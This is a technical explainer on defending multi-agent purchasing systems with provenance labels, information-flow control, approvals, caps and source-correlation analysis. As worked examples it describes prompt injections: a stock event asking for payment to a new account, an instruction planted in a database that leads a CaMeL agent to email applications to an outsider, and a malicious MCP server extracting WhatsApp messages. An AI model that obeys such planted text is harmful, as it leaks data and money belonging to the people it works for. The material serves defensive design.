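A provenance label records where a piece of data came from. The simplest version marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a second label lists who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter of each label, so anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If the firm and its supplier may both read a negotiated price, but only the firm may read its budget, then only the firm may read a sentence that mentions the price and the budget.

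Under information-flow control, the harness checks those labels against a policy before each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies, neither of which requires anyone to recognise an attack. An action with consequences may go ahead only if trusted data led to it, and a message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

A signature can verify who sent an output, but a verified sender can still pass on a harmful instruction. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) therefore proposes keeping the verified origin attached to the data as a label after delivery and checking it before any protected operation. The purchasing firm would then store the label "from the news vendor" with each summary and decide separately which operations news may influence.

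Labelling is crude with language models because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context window affected an answer. The safe rule is to give every answer the combined label of everything in the window. After one news summary enters the window, all the model's later outputs count as untrusted, even an order unrelated to the news. *APPA* (2026) describes a looser approach that tracks only the inputs estimated to have influenced an answer. This allows more work, but the protection can fail if the estimate is wrong.

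### A stock figure and a payee

Suppose the firm needs 5,000 boxes of gloves and will buy as many of them as the supplier has. A stock event reports 3,000 boxes and adds a note asking customers to pay a new account, number 7741. The firm wrote this short program before the event arrived:

```
1  event    = next_event("supplier")
2  stock    = read_number(event, "boxes")
3  need     = forecast("gloves")
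4  payee    = contract("supplier", "account")
5  quantity = min(stock, need)
6  order_and_pay(payee, quantity)
```

The policy for `order_and_pay` requires a trusted payee. It accepts an untrusted quantity, provided that it is a whole number no greater than 5,000.

| Line | Result | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The whole event, including the note | Untrusted | Another firm wrote it |
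| 2 | 3,000 | Untrusted number | It comes from the event |
| 3 | 5,000 | Trusted | It comes from the firm's own records |
| 4 | Account 1182 | Trusted | It comes from the signed contract |
| 5 | 3,000 | Untrusted number | One of its two inputs is untrusted |
| 6 | The order goes ahead | Allowed | The payee is trusted and the quantity is within the limit |

If line 4 took the account from the event instead, the payee would be 7741 with an untrusted label, and the harness would refuse line 6. It would refuse even if the supplier had changed banks, because the policy checks where the number came from, not whether it is correct. For the new account to be trusted, somebody at the firm would have to call the supplier on a number from the contract and update the firm's records.

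The supplier can still do some harm by misreporting the quantity. A false report of one box would lead the firm to order one box. But no stock figure can make the firm buy more than 5,000 boxes or pay a stranger.

The event can also choose the payee indirectly. Suppose the contract lists two accounts, and the program uses the second one if the event mentions a flood. Both account numbers come from the contract, so simple tracking labels the payee as trusted, although the event picked it. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers data that moves directly from one place to another, but not choices that depend on data. They argue that a rule covering both would block too much to be practical. The firm can avoid the problem here by allowing only one account per supplier.

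### What CaMeL and FIDES cost in completed tasks

Two designs from 2025 combine these measures. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planner turns the user's request into a Python program before seeing any data, and an interpreter runs the program while tracking where each value came from. In FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, the planner works one step at a time. FIDES stores untrusted values in variables, and the planner can read one if necessary, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted.

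Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, with attacks planted in the data. The table gives the percentage of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | No defence | Labels and policy checks alone | FIDES with policy checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
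| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The averages across the four settings are about 84%, 42% and 50%. Against the undefended agent, 152 attacks succeeded. None succeeded against FIDES with policy checks on, but 21 did with the checks off, because nothing then stopped the planner from opening a variable and following the instructions in it.

The zero result depends on some favourable assumptions. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every source of attack in the benchmark, whereas a real firm would have to guess where attacks might come from. They also excluded a few cases that the benchmark had counted as successful attacks, including some that altered a text without changing the agent's actions. For the purchasing firm, a weekly report that wrongly praises brand B would be such a case, and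 a buyer might act on it.

The policy was meant to block many of the lost tasks. In banking, several tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Paying an invoice that arrives by email has the same structure, so the purchasing firm should expect to lose tasks like this too. A better model recovered some of the other lost tasks, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

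*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates to four others. Running CaMeL on every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. In some, an agent couldn't find the requested date range and returned a nearby one, which the prewritten program then used. In the same way, a purchasing program could accept a Monday delivery instead of a Friday one unless its code compares the two dates.

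Foerster and colleagues report that their version of CaMeL for computer use retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counts as done if any of five attempts succeeds. The first attempt succeeded on 28% of the same tasks. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again with the full history at every step.

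A stock feed should suit CaMeL better than these benchmarks do because the same kind of event arrives every time. The firm can write one program, have a person review it, and run it on each event. CaMeL's interpreter still has weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's flexible types and error handling make a program hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

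### When text passes through another firm's agent

The guarantees can fail when one protected agent sends a request to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to summarise some job applications and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the applications to an outsider. The first agent fetched the data and the second summarised it, both without exposing their planners to the instruction. The second agent then included the summary in its request to the third. CaMeL treats a user's request as trusted, and the third agent's user was the second agent, so the third agent's planner read the planted instruction as part of the request and added a step to email the outsider.

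The researchers call this boundary laundering and propose a protocol, multi-CaMeL, to fix it. A request to another agent contains an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which it doesn't. The sender's interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction, and the variables are sent with their labels.

Multi-CaMeL was tested on a version of AgentDojo that splits each task among several agents, with 949 attack cases per model. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent all used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so these attacks were too weak to show any benefit for that model. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered performance by a further 3.2 percentage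 points on average.

Those agents formed a hierarchy, with requests passing down from one agent at the top. The researchers leave message queues, shared memory and exchanges between equals to future work, and a federation uses all of these. When the agents belong to different firms, the purchasing firm can run the interpreter on its own agent but can't check that the supplier also runs one. A2A messages already separate text from structured data, but this separation is based on format and doesn't show how far the content should be trusted.

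The sister company's agent might publish a lesson that brand B is more reliable. If it took the idea from the news product, which took it from an anonymous review, the review's original label was lost at the first summary. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains that models lose labels when they paraphrase and combine inputs, and that treating everything derived from those inputs as untrusted would prevent much of an agent's useful work. Whenever an event arrives, the purchasing firm has to choose between labeling it "sister company", which risks trusting an anonymous reviewer, and labeling it untrusted, which means losing the use of the sister company's honest reports on prices.

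Labels could cross the boundary between the two companies if they adopted a common layer for their messages. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) demonstrates this with two agents, where the label on a message from the first blocked a critical action by the second. The guarantee covers only messages that pass through the layer, so the same advice repeated by ordinary email would not carry the label.

Labels can also disappear inside one firm. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a case in which one session saves a forecast to memory and a later session uses it in a report. FIDES did not detect the connection because its labels ended with the first session. The remedy is to save the label with the forecast. *Kairos* (2026) applies a blunter rule that gives anything an agent writes the merged labels of everything the agent read beforehand. Under that rule, the purchasing agent's note to order brand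 B would still be marked untrusted next month.

### Asking a person

When the policy refuses an action, the harness can ask a person instead of stopping, which affects how to judge the drop in completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues, who also work on FIDES, argue that earlier studies made an unfair comparison. Those studies allowed the defended agent no human help and compared it with an undefended agent that no careful firm would let spend money without approval.

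Prudentia's developers counted how many AgentDojo tasks each agent design finished without human approval, in a setting where every consequential action needs either a passed policy check or a person's consent. With the o3-mini model, an agent without labels finished 24.3%, one with basic labels 35.5%, FIDES 50.1%, and Prudentia 59.1%. Prudentia enforces policies the same way FIDES does, but it also tells the planner about them so that the planner can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks in total (73.2% against 75.7%).

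Prudentia can also ask a person to approve data instead of actions. If an email contains ten jobs, the person can approve the email once instead of approving each job, and the agent can then do all ten. But one mistake can then do more harm, because a reviewer who misses a hidden instruction in the email has approved everything that follows from it.

No people took part in these tests, and the counts assume that a person would approve every harmless request and stop every harmful one. Kolluri and colleagues cite research on confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start to approve them without reading. Fewer prompts should help, and so should more informative ones. For the account change described earlier, a reviewer could easily approve "Pay $3,900 to account 7741?" without noticing a problem. A prompt stating that the account number came from a stock event and differs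 from the one in the contract gives the reviewer a reason to stop. The harness should write that prompt from the labels, since a model that has read the attacker's text might describe the change as routine.

### Caps and revocation

A cap limits the damage when other safeguards fail. If the ordering software allows four orders a day of at most $5,000 each, a hijacked agent can spend at most $20,000 a day, or $60,000 if the firm takes three days to notice. The firm can also limit how many emails the agent sends and how often events can trigger it. The spending cap will also stop the firm from buying what it needs in a real shortage, so someone has to be able to raise it quickly.

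An attacker who knows about the cap can stay below it. A cap at each firm also doesn't limit the total earned from a planted recommendation across a federation. If 100 subscribers each place one order of $5,000 for brand B, its seller receives $500,000 without any firm's software detecting anything unusual.

Revocation means withdrawing a permission or ending a subscription. It works best when permissions are short-lived, like the purchasing agent's token for one order, because a token that expires in minutes does little harm if the firm is slow to revoke it. Revocation can't recall an order or a leaked price. It also doesn't remove what the agent has already saved, such as the advice to order brand B, and the firm can find that advice only if the agent's notes record their sources. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends version history, expiry dates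 and rollback for agents' memories, and adds that the problem gets harder once a memory has passed to other agents.

### The NSA's guidance

In May 2026 the US National Security Agency published advice for organisations that use MCP. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) treats the protocol's security as something each organisation has to add for itself. Much of the advice matches the measures above:

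- divide agents, tools and models into zones with different levels of trust, and keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data;
- check every input against a schema, an expected range and a maximum size;
- treat every output as untrusted input to the next step, even if it comes from a component that the organisation has already vetted;
- sign messages, and give them expiry times and protection against replay;
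- send outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows only listed addresses;
- log each tool call with its parameters and the identities involved.

The guidance also warns that some MCP software can't record approvals, and that a server a user has approved can often change its abilities or its access to data without asking again. It adds that MCP doesn't require servers to support revoking or expiring access tokens. The purchasing firm should therefore ask each publisher how quickly it can cancel a token, and test the answer.

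The document reports no tests of its own, so it shows what the agency recommends, but not how well the measures work. It also predates the July specification, which removed sessions, so its warnings about hijacked sessions are partly out of date. Scanning outputs for forbidden keywords, as it suggests, wouldn't catch the planted review. The outgoing proxy is more useful because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It would stop the purchasing agent from sending contracts to an unknown address, but not from leaking a negotiated price in the notes of an order to an approved supplier.

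### What a subscription gives away

A subscription also gives the publisher information about the subscriber. If the purchasing firm asks for an alert when gloves fall below $7.00 a box, the supplier learns the price the firm is waiting for. If it asks the news vendor for recalls of 12 particular products, the vendor learns what the firm buys. The confidentiality rules for messages should cover these requests too. If the agent derived a filter from a contract, the harness shouldn't send that filter to anyone who isn't allowed to read the contract.

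The timing of an agent's requests can reveal more. Suppose the harness wakes the model when the supplier's stock falls below a certain level, and the agent then asks for a quote within a minute. The supplier could find that level by reporting invented stock figures and watching for the request. If the level is between 0 and 40,000 boxes, a report of 20,000 shows which half it is in, and each further report halves the range again. Five reports would narrow it to a range of 1,250 boxes. Label tracking wouldn't prevent this, since the harness never sends the level itself. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES doesn't cover leaks through timing, and accept that someone who can see an agent's sequence of actions may infer some private information from it.

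The firm can hide which products interest it by subscribing to the whole catalogue and filtering the events itself. Even if the catalogue had 500 products and each produced an event every five minutes, ordinary code would have to sort fewer than two events a second. The firm can hide when it needs quotes by asking for them once a day regardless, but it would then respond more slowly to a real shortage.

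A publisher can also use the subscriber to get information from another publisher. The NSA describes a demonstration with an MCP server for WhatsApp, where the tool descriptions of a second, malicious server led the client to disclose the user's messages. The malicious server provided harmless instructions when the user installed it and changed them later. If the purchasing firm handles each publisher in a separate instance with its own context, the instance connected to the news vendor's server has no supplier prices to disclose.

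The firm cannot stop the supplier from learning much about its behaviour from the orders it places, so broad filters and fixed schedules are more useful against publishers that never see an order, such as the news vendor.

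## Whether more sources give a better answer

The purchasing firm has to guard against every feed it reads, and it reveals something about itself to every publisher, so an extra subscription needs to bring some benefit. The publisher may have specialised knowledge, as the supplier's agent does from warehouse records that nobody else can open. It may have fresher data, since a language model's training ends months before most people use it, while a stock event can be seconds old. Or it may help the firm check what it has already heard. If the supplier blames a late delivery on a port strike, the news product can confirm that there is a strike.

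One good source is enough for specialised knowledge or fresh data. A second source is useful as a check only if it probably wouldn't have made the same mistake as the first.

### The Federation of Agents experiment

Giusti, Werner and colleagues at CERN built a system in which specialised agents answer a question together, described in *Federation of Agents* (2025). Each agent publishes a searchable profile called a versioned capability vector, which contains numerical summaries of the agent's abilities and rules of behaviour, a compact list of skills, its resource needs, the policies it complies with, and a version number. An agent broadcasts a new version when its abilities or rules change.

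A central program, the orchestrator, receives each question. Up to four suitable agents propose ways to divide it, and the orchestrator merges the proposals into two to four subtasks. It then scores every agent for every subtask:

score = similarity of skills × policy check × resource fit × similarity of rules

The policy check is 0 or 1, so an agent without a required permission scores 0 however skilled it is. The orchestrator assigns the subtasks based on these scores and each agent's past performance.

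The agents communicate through MQTT, a lightweight, broker-based publish-and-subscribe protocol. Agents with the same subtask join a shared channel, where they post drafts, criticise each other's work and revise their own for up to three rounds. The orchestrator subscribes to all the channels and combines the finished answers.

The researchers tested the system on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. They used four agents based on small open models, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The system scored 0.13 out of 1. The paper describes this as 13 times the score of the best single agent, MedGemma, and 6.5 times that of an ensemble that averaged the four agents' answers without coordination. These ratios imply baseline scores of about 0.01 and 0.02.

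The 13-fold improvement is a gain of 12 points out of 100, and a ratio is a poor measure when the baseline is so close to zero. The federation took nearly nine minutes per question on average, and the researchers didn't compare it with one agent given the same amount of computing. The grader was a larger MedGemma model, which might have favoured answers from its own family. A more useful result is that performance was markedly worse when the orchestrator assigned subtasks at random instead of using the agents' profiles, which suggests that matching agents to subtasks helped.

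All the agents shared one orchestrator and ran on one workstation, so they count as a single agent system under the test of separate operators. The experiment provides little evidence about publishers with their own interests, and the researchers list agents that misrepresent their abilities as an open problem.

### What ten agreeing sources are worth

Suppose ten publishers forecast when a shipment will arrive, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 hours. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the average of the ten forecasts has a typical error of about 3.2 hours. But if all ten rely on the same port timetable, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging will help much less.

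For *n* sources whose errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of *r* between each pair, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the version of this formula for right-or-wrong answers by adding the variances of the individual answers to the covariances of all the pairs. An average of *m* independent sources would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

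*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6, independent sources. Their average forecast has a typical error of 8 hours, only slightly better than the 10 hours of a single forecast.

| Number of sources | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
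| 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that, however many sources there are, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between them. When *r* is 0.6, the limit is 1.67.

The effective number of sources describes the error of an average, and a majority vote can be more accurate than that many independent sources would be. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers voters who all copy one answer some of the time and otherwise decide independently. Suppose nine sources are each right 70% of the time and all copy the same answer in 60% of cases. The correlation is 0.6 and the effective number is about 1.6. But the majority is right in 70% of the copied cases and 90% of the others, or 78% overall. Two independent sources, with a coin toss to settle disagreements, would be right only 70% of the time.

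### Counting one report twice

Suppose the purchasing agent assigns a 50% probability to a port having closed. It then receives a news report of the closure, and such a report is four times as likely if the port is closed as if it is open. This likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds of closure from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A second, independent report with the same likelihood ratio raises the odds to 16:1, or 94%.

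If the second publisher only repeated the first, it would have reported the same thing whether or not the port was closed, so its report adds no evidence and the right estimate is still 80%. A firm that changes carriers only when it is at least 90% sure should wait, but an agent that counts the report twice will make the change. The agent will expect to be wrong about one time in 17, but it will actually be wrong one time in five.

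Often the agent won't know whether a report is a copy. Suppose each publisher reports a closure 80% of the time when the port is closed and 20% of the time when it is open, and the second publisher has a 50% chance of copying the first. If the port is closed, both will report a closure 72% of the time (half of 80% plus half of 64%). If it is open, both will do so 12% of the time (half of 20% plus half of 4%). The combined likelihood ratio is 6, which raises even odds of a closure to a probability of 86%. A 50% chance of copying therefore removes more than half of the benefit of the second report.

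### Mistakes that models share

Publishers can also make the same mistake without copying each other, because their models may have learned from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models on the Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with an expected 13%.

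Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did so, even after accounting for these similarities. A firm that subscribes only to the best available models may therefore catch fewer errors by comparing their answers than it expects.

Random guessing is a low baseline for shared errors, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong, and attributed the agreement to flaws in the test.

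In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

| Task | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Predicted for independent votes |
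| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

On the first task, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent voters would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The three most correlated pairs were each made up of models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.603. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

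The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and many of the items were ambiguous. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result, because the effective number rose only to 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. The comparison with the best single model is a little unfair to the panel, since nobody can identify the best model without already having the answers.

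Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three tasks and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. Both studies drew on the same collection of questions, so they aren't fully independent sources. Li and colleagues also tested a different panel of 32 models on spotting toxic comments and found 1.68 effective votes.

They then looked for better panels of five or seven models. Starting with a panel of the most accurate models, they could always improve both accuracy and diversity by replacing one or two members. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, but the results suggest that a firm shouldn't choose its fifth feed on accuracy alone.

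The purchasing firm can estimate the correlation for its own publishers. Suppose two of them forecast the same 100 deliveries and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, both should be wrong on about 4 deliveries. If both are wrong on 12, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5, and the pair is worth about 1.3 independent sources.

This calculation requires the actual delivery dates, because the rate at which publishers agree includes both shared mistakes and shared correct answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated a correlation of about 0.52 between the outputs of five models, which would make them worth 1.6 independent models. But some of that correlation could come from the models giving the same correct answers.

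Correlated models can also affect people outside the federation. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not all be error. Still, a glove manufacturer that one purchasing agent wrongly rejects could be rejected by most of the others too.

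### Errors when agents work together

The way agents exchange their work also affects how many mistakes reach the final answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with the same computing budget. It tested 260 configurations of nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5 families on six sets of tasks.

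In the simplest team, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In another, a coordinator divided the work and checked the results. The table shows the relative difference between each of these teams' success rates and a single agent's.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
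| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

A third kind of team, in which agents debated as equals, did best on the web tasks (+9.2%) and the office tasks (+5.6%). Across all the tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

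Financial analysis divides naturally into parts. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings, and a coordinator can combine the findings. In the planning task, each step depends on the one before, so extra agents mostly used the budget on messages. Choosing a glove supplier looks more like the financial task, because stock, price and recalls are separate questions, while rearranging a week's deliveries around a cancelled lorry looks more like the planning task.

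Teams were also less useful when a single agent's success rate was already above about 45%. This was one of the study's more reliable results, though the software and command-line tests used only 20 items per configuration, so individual figures there could be off by about 20 percentage points. Mixing models didn't reliably help. On the web task, coordinated teams of mixed models averaged 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model.

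The study also reports "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 for coordinated ones. These estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and separate agents on 63.0%, which is 1.18 times as many, not 17 times.

According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), if *n* agents do separate parts of a job, nobody checks their work, and one mistake ruins the result, the job is at most *n* times as likely to fail as a single agent. With four agents that each fail 5% of the time, the job fails 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), or 3.7 times as often. A 17.2-fold increase would need at least 18 agents, but the study's largest teams had nine.

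A checker helps only if it sometimes disagrees. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models give one another more persuasive reasons and so reach near-total consensus with very little correction, while smaller models stay more independent. Kim, Gu and colleagues found more correction. Their coordinated and debating teams made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, but their overall success rates were close to the single agent's (46.3% and 47.7%, against 46.6%).

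*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining the reasoning behind answers instead of counting them. If three publishers predict a shortage, the purchasing firm's harness could request the evidence behind each prediction. One warehouse count would be stronger evidence than three summaries of the same article.

### Reports that cite each other

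Publishers that read each other's feeds can turn a guess into an apparent fact. Suppose that on Monday, the sister company's agent sees one late lorry and reports possible delays at the port. On Tuesday, the news product reads this and publishes a summary saying that buyers are reporting delays. On Wednesday, the sister company's agent reads the summary, takes it as confirmation, and publishes a warning of confirmed delays. The purchasing agent now has matching reports from two publishers, both based only on the same late lorry.

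If two publishers each treat every new message from the other as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, their confidence rises from 80% to 94%, then 98.5%, then 99.6%, even though no one has checked the port again.

Researchers lose track of where findings come from too. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) credits the 17-fold figure to Cemri and colleagues, who wrote an earlier paper classifying multi-agent system failures. The same passage then cites a Google Research evaluation of 180 agent configurations, which appears to be an earlier version of the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues. It therefore presents one study as two sources, and it treats a figure for extra work as a measure of how far errors multiply.

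Old information can also look new. If the news product publishes a summary on Thursday that uses Monday's stock figure, the message has Thursday's date and a valid signature. The purchasing agent may prefer it to a direct stock report from Wednesday. Similarly, when the supplier withdraws a wrong figure, summaries based on it can stay in circulation.

### What a provenance record would need

A provenance label such as "from the news vendor" isn't detailed enough to catch these problems. Each output would also need a record of what its publisher derived it from.

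| Part of the record | What it helps to detect |
| --- | --- |
| An id for the output, its publisher and the claim it makes | A claim that returns to the publisher that started it |
| The ids of the outputs and observations it used | Two reports with the same origin |
| Whether the publisher observed, copied, summarised or inferred the claim | A guess that later reports present as a fact |
| The time of the original observation, as well as the time of publication | Old information in a new message |
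| An expiry time | A figure that is too old to use |
| The ids of any outputs it corrects or withdraws | A summary based on a withdrawn figure |
| The model and version that wrote it | Publishers likely to make similar mistakes |

The purchasing firm's harness can follow the ids from each report back to the original observations. In the port example, both reports lead back to the same late lorry, so the harness counts them as one piece of evidence. Searching a single path for a repeated id wouldn't find the loop, because Wednesday's warning has a different id from Monday's. The harness has to detect that the path leads from the sister company to the news product and back to the sister company's earlier version of the same claim.

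The observation times would show that nobody has checked the port since Monday. If the harness treated reports of port delays as out of date after 24 hours, it would ignore Wednesday's warning until someone supplied a new observation.

Publishers that don't want to reveal their sources could give each original observation a random id and attach that id to everything derived from the observation. The purchasing firm would then see that two reports share an origin without learning what the origin is. This works only if every publisher along the way keeps the id, and a publisher that reads an ordinary web page may find no id to keep.

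These records have the same weakness as labels, since nobody can reliably tell which inputs a language model used. If publishers list everything in the context window, two reports might seem to share an origin only because both models read the same contract. Giusti and colleagues have their agents attach provenance metadata to every message, but they don't report testing whether it reveals repeated evidence.

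Even complete records wouldn't reveal mistakes that two models learned in training. Two publishers could start from separate observations and misread them in the same way, so the firm would still need to compare their past errors.

### Training on what a feed delivers

Training on a publisher's outputs, unlike reading them, changes the model's weights. If the purchasing firm fine-tunes its model on a year of news summaries, the agent may start to make the news product's mistakes on its own. The news product would then be a weaker check on the agent.

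Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that when each generation of models was trained on the previous generation's outputs, the models gradually lost rare content and became worse, an effect called model collapse. Rare content can be lost in sampling. If a fact appears in one sentence in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a model that learns only from that sample can't pass the fact on.

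Gerstgrasser and colleagues narrowed the claim in 2024. In their experiments, collapse didn't occur when they added each generation's outputs to the original human data instead of replacing it. A firm that adds some AI summaries to its own records is closer to adding data than replacing it, though its model can still learn errors from the summaries.

Training one model on another's output can also pass on traits that a person wouldn't notice in the text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. In one example, they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers, and the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also with a smaller Qwen model. Cloud and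 colleagues found that it depended on the teacher and student sharing the same base model or closely related ones.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, other training methods may avoid the problem. The researchers studied openly available models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. This also makes their explanation harder to check for the GPT models.

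The sister company's outputs are the riskiest training data for the purchasing firm in this respect, because both companies' agents run the same model. Filtering those outputs for bad advice might not remove an unwanted trait. The firm's agent can still read them, and the firm can use the publisher and model fields in the provenance records to exclude them from training.

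## Connecting instances of the same system

The purchasing firm and its sister company should treat their purchasing agents as two separate agents, because the contracts, customer records and prices in each agent's context window belong to that agent's own company. This applies even though both agents run the same software on the same model, deal with many of the same suppliers, and could probably follow each other's notes without much explanation.

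### Three kinds of connection

What two instances may share depends on who runs them.

| | One operator, shared memory | One product, different customers | Different products, same model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | The parent company runs both purchasing agents | Each company runs its own purchasing agent | The purchasing agent and the news product |
| What they may share | Notes, task lists and lessons | Whatever the two companies agree on | The published feed |
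| Who may authorise it | The operator, within its contracts | Both companies | The news vendor and its subscriber |
| Whose data could cross | Both companies', their suppliers' and their hospitals' | The same, plus other customers' if the vendor pools data | Anything either side puts in a message or filter |

Even when one operator runs every instance, it can't share everything between them. A glove manufacturer may have given the purchasing firm a discount on condition that it keeps the price from all other buyers, including companies in the same group. The parent company can authorise a shared memory, but only the manufacturer can waive that condition.

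If each company runs its own copy, the software vendor has no right to authorise an exchange between them, because it doesn't own what either copy has read. The vendor could still create an exchange by offering a feature that collects lessons from every customer's copy and passes them to the others. This would connect the purchasing firm to its rivals as well as to its sister company, so the firm should check the vendor's terms for such a feature.

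Two products don't exchange anything just because they use the same model. Each call to the model contains only the text that one product's harness sends. However, the products tend to make the same mistakes and be vulnerable to the same planted text, as earlier sections described. Both operators also depend on the model developer's rules about storing and training on customers' data.

The agents themselves can't authorise an exchange in any of these cases. If the sister company's agent asks for a copy of the glove contract, the purchasing firm's harness should treat this as a request from another company.

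### One memory with many readers

Suppose a carrier's booking system rejects hospital deliveries that lack a loading-bay code. One instance spends 40 minutes working this out and saves a note. If 11 other instances read the note instead of repeating the work, they save more than seven hours in total. Instances with a shared task list can also divide a job, with one checking recalls while another compares quotes.

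A false note reaches the same 11 readers. In the simple model of spread described earlier, *k* becomes the number of instances that read the memory, including any that the operator starts months later. The operator can reduce this risk by letting every instance read the shared memory but only propose new notes, which a person or ordinary code then accepts or rejects. The check can be light for a loading-bay code, since a wrong one does little harm, but it needs to be much stricter for a note that recommends a new supplier.

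Shared memory also weakens checks between instances. If one instance must approve another's orders, but both have read the same false warning of a shortage, the approving instance will probably approve a mistaken order.

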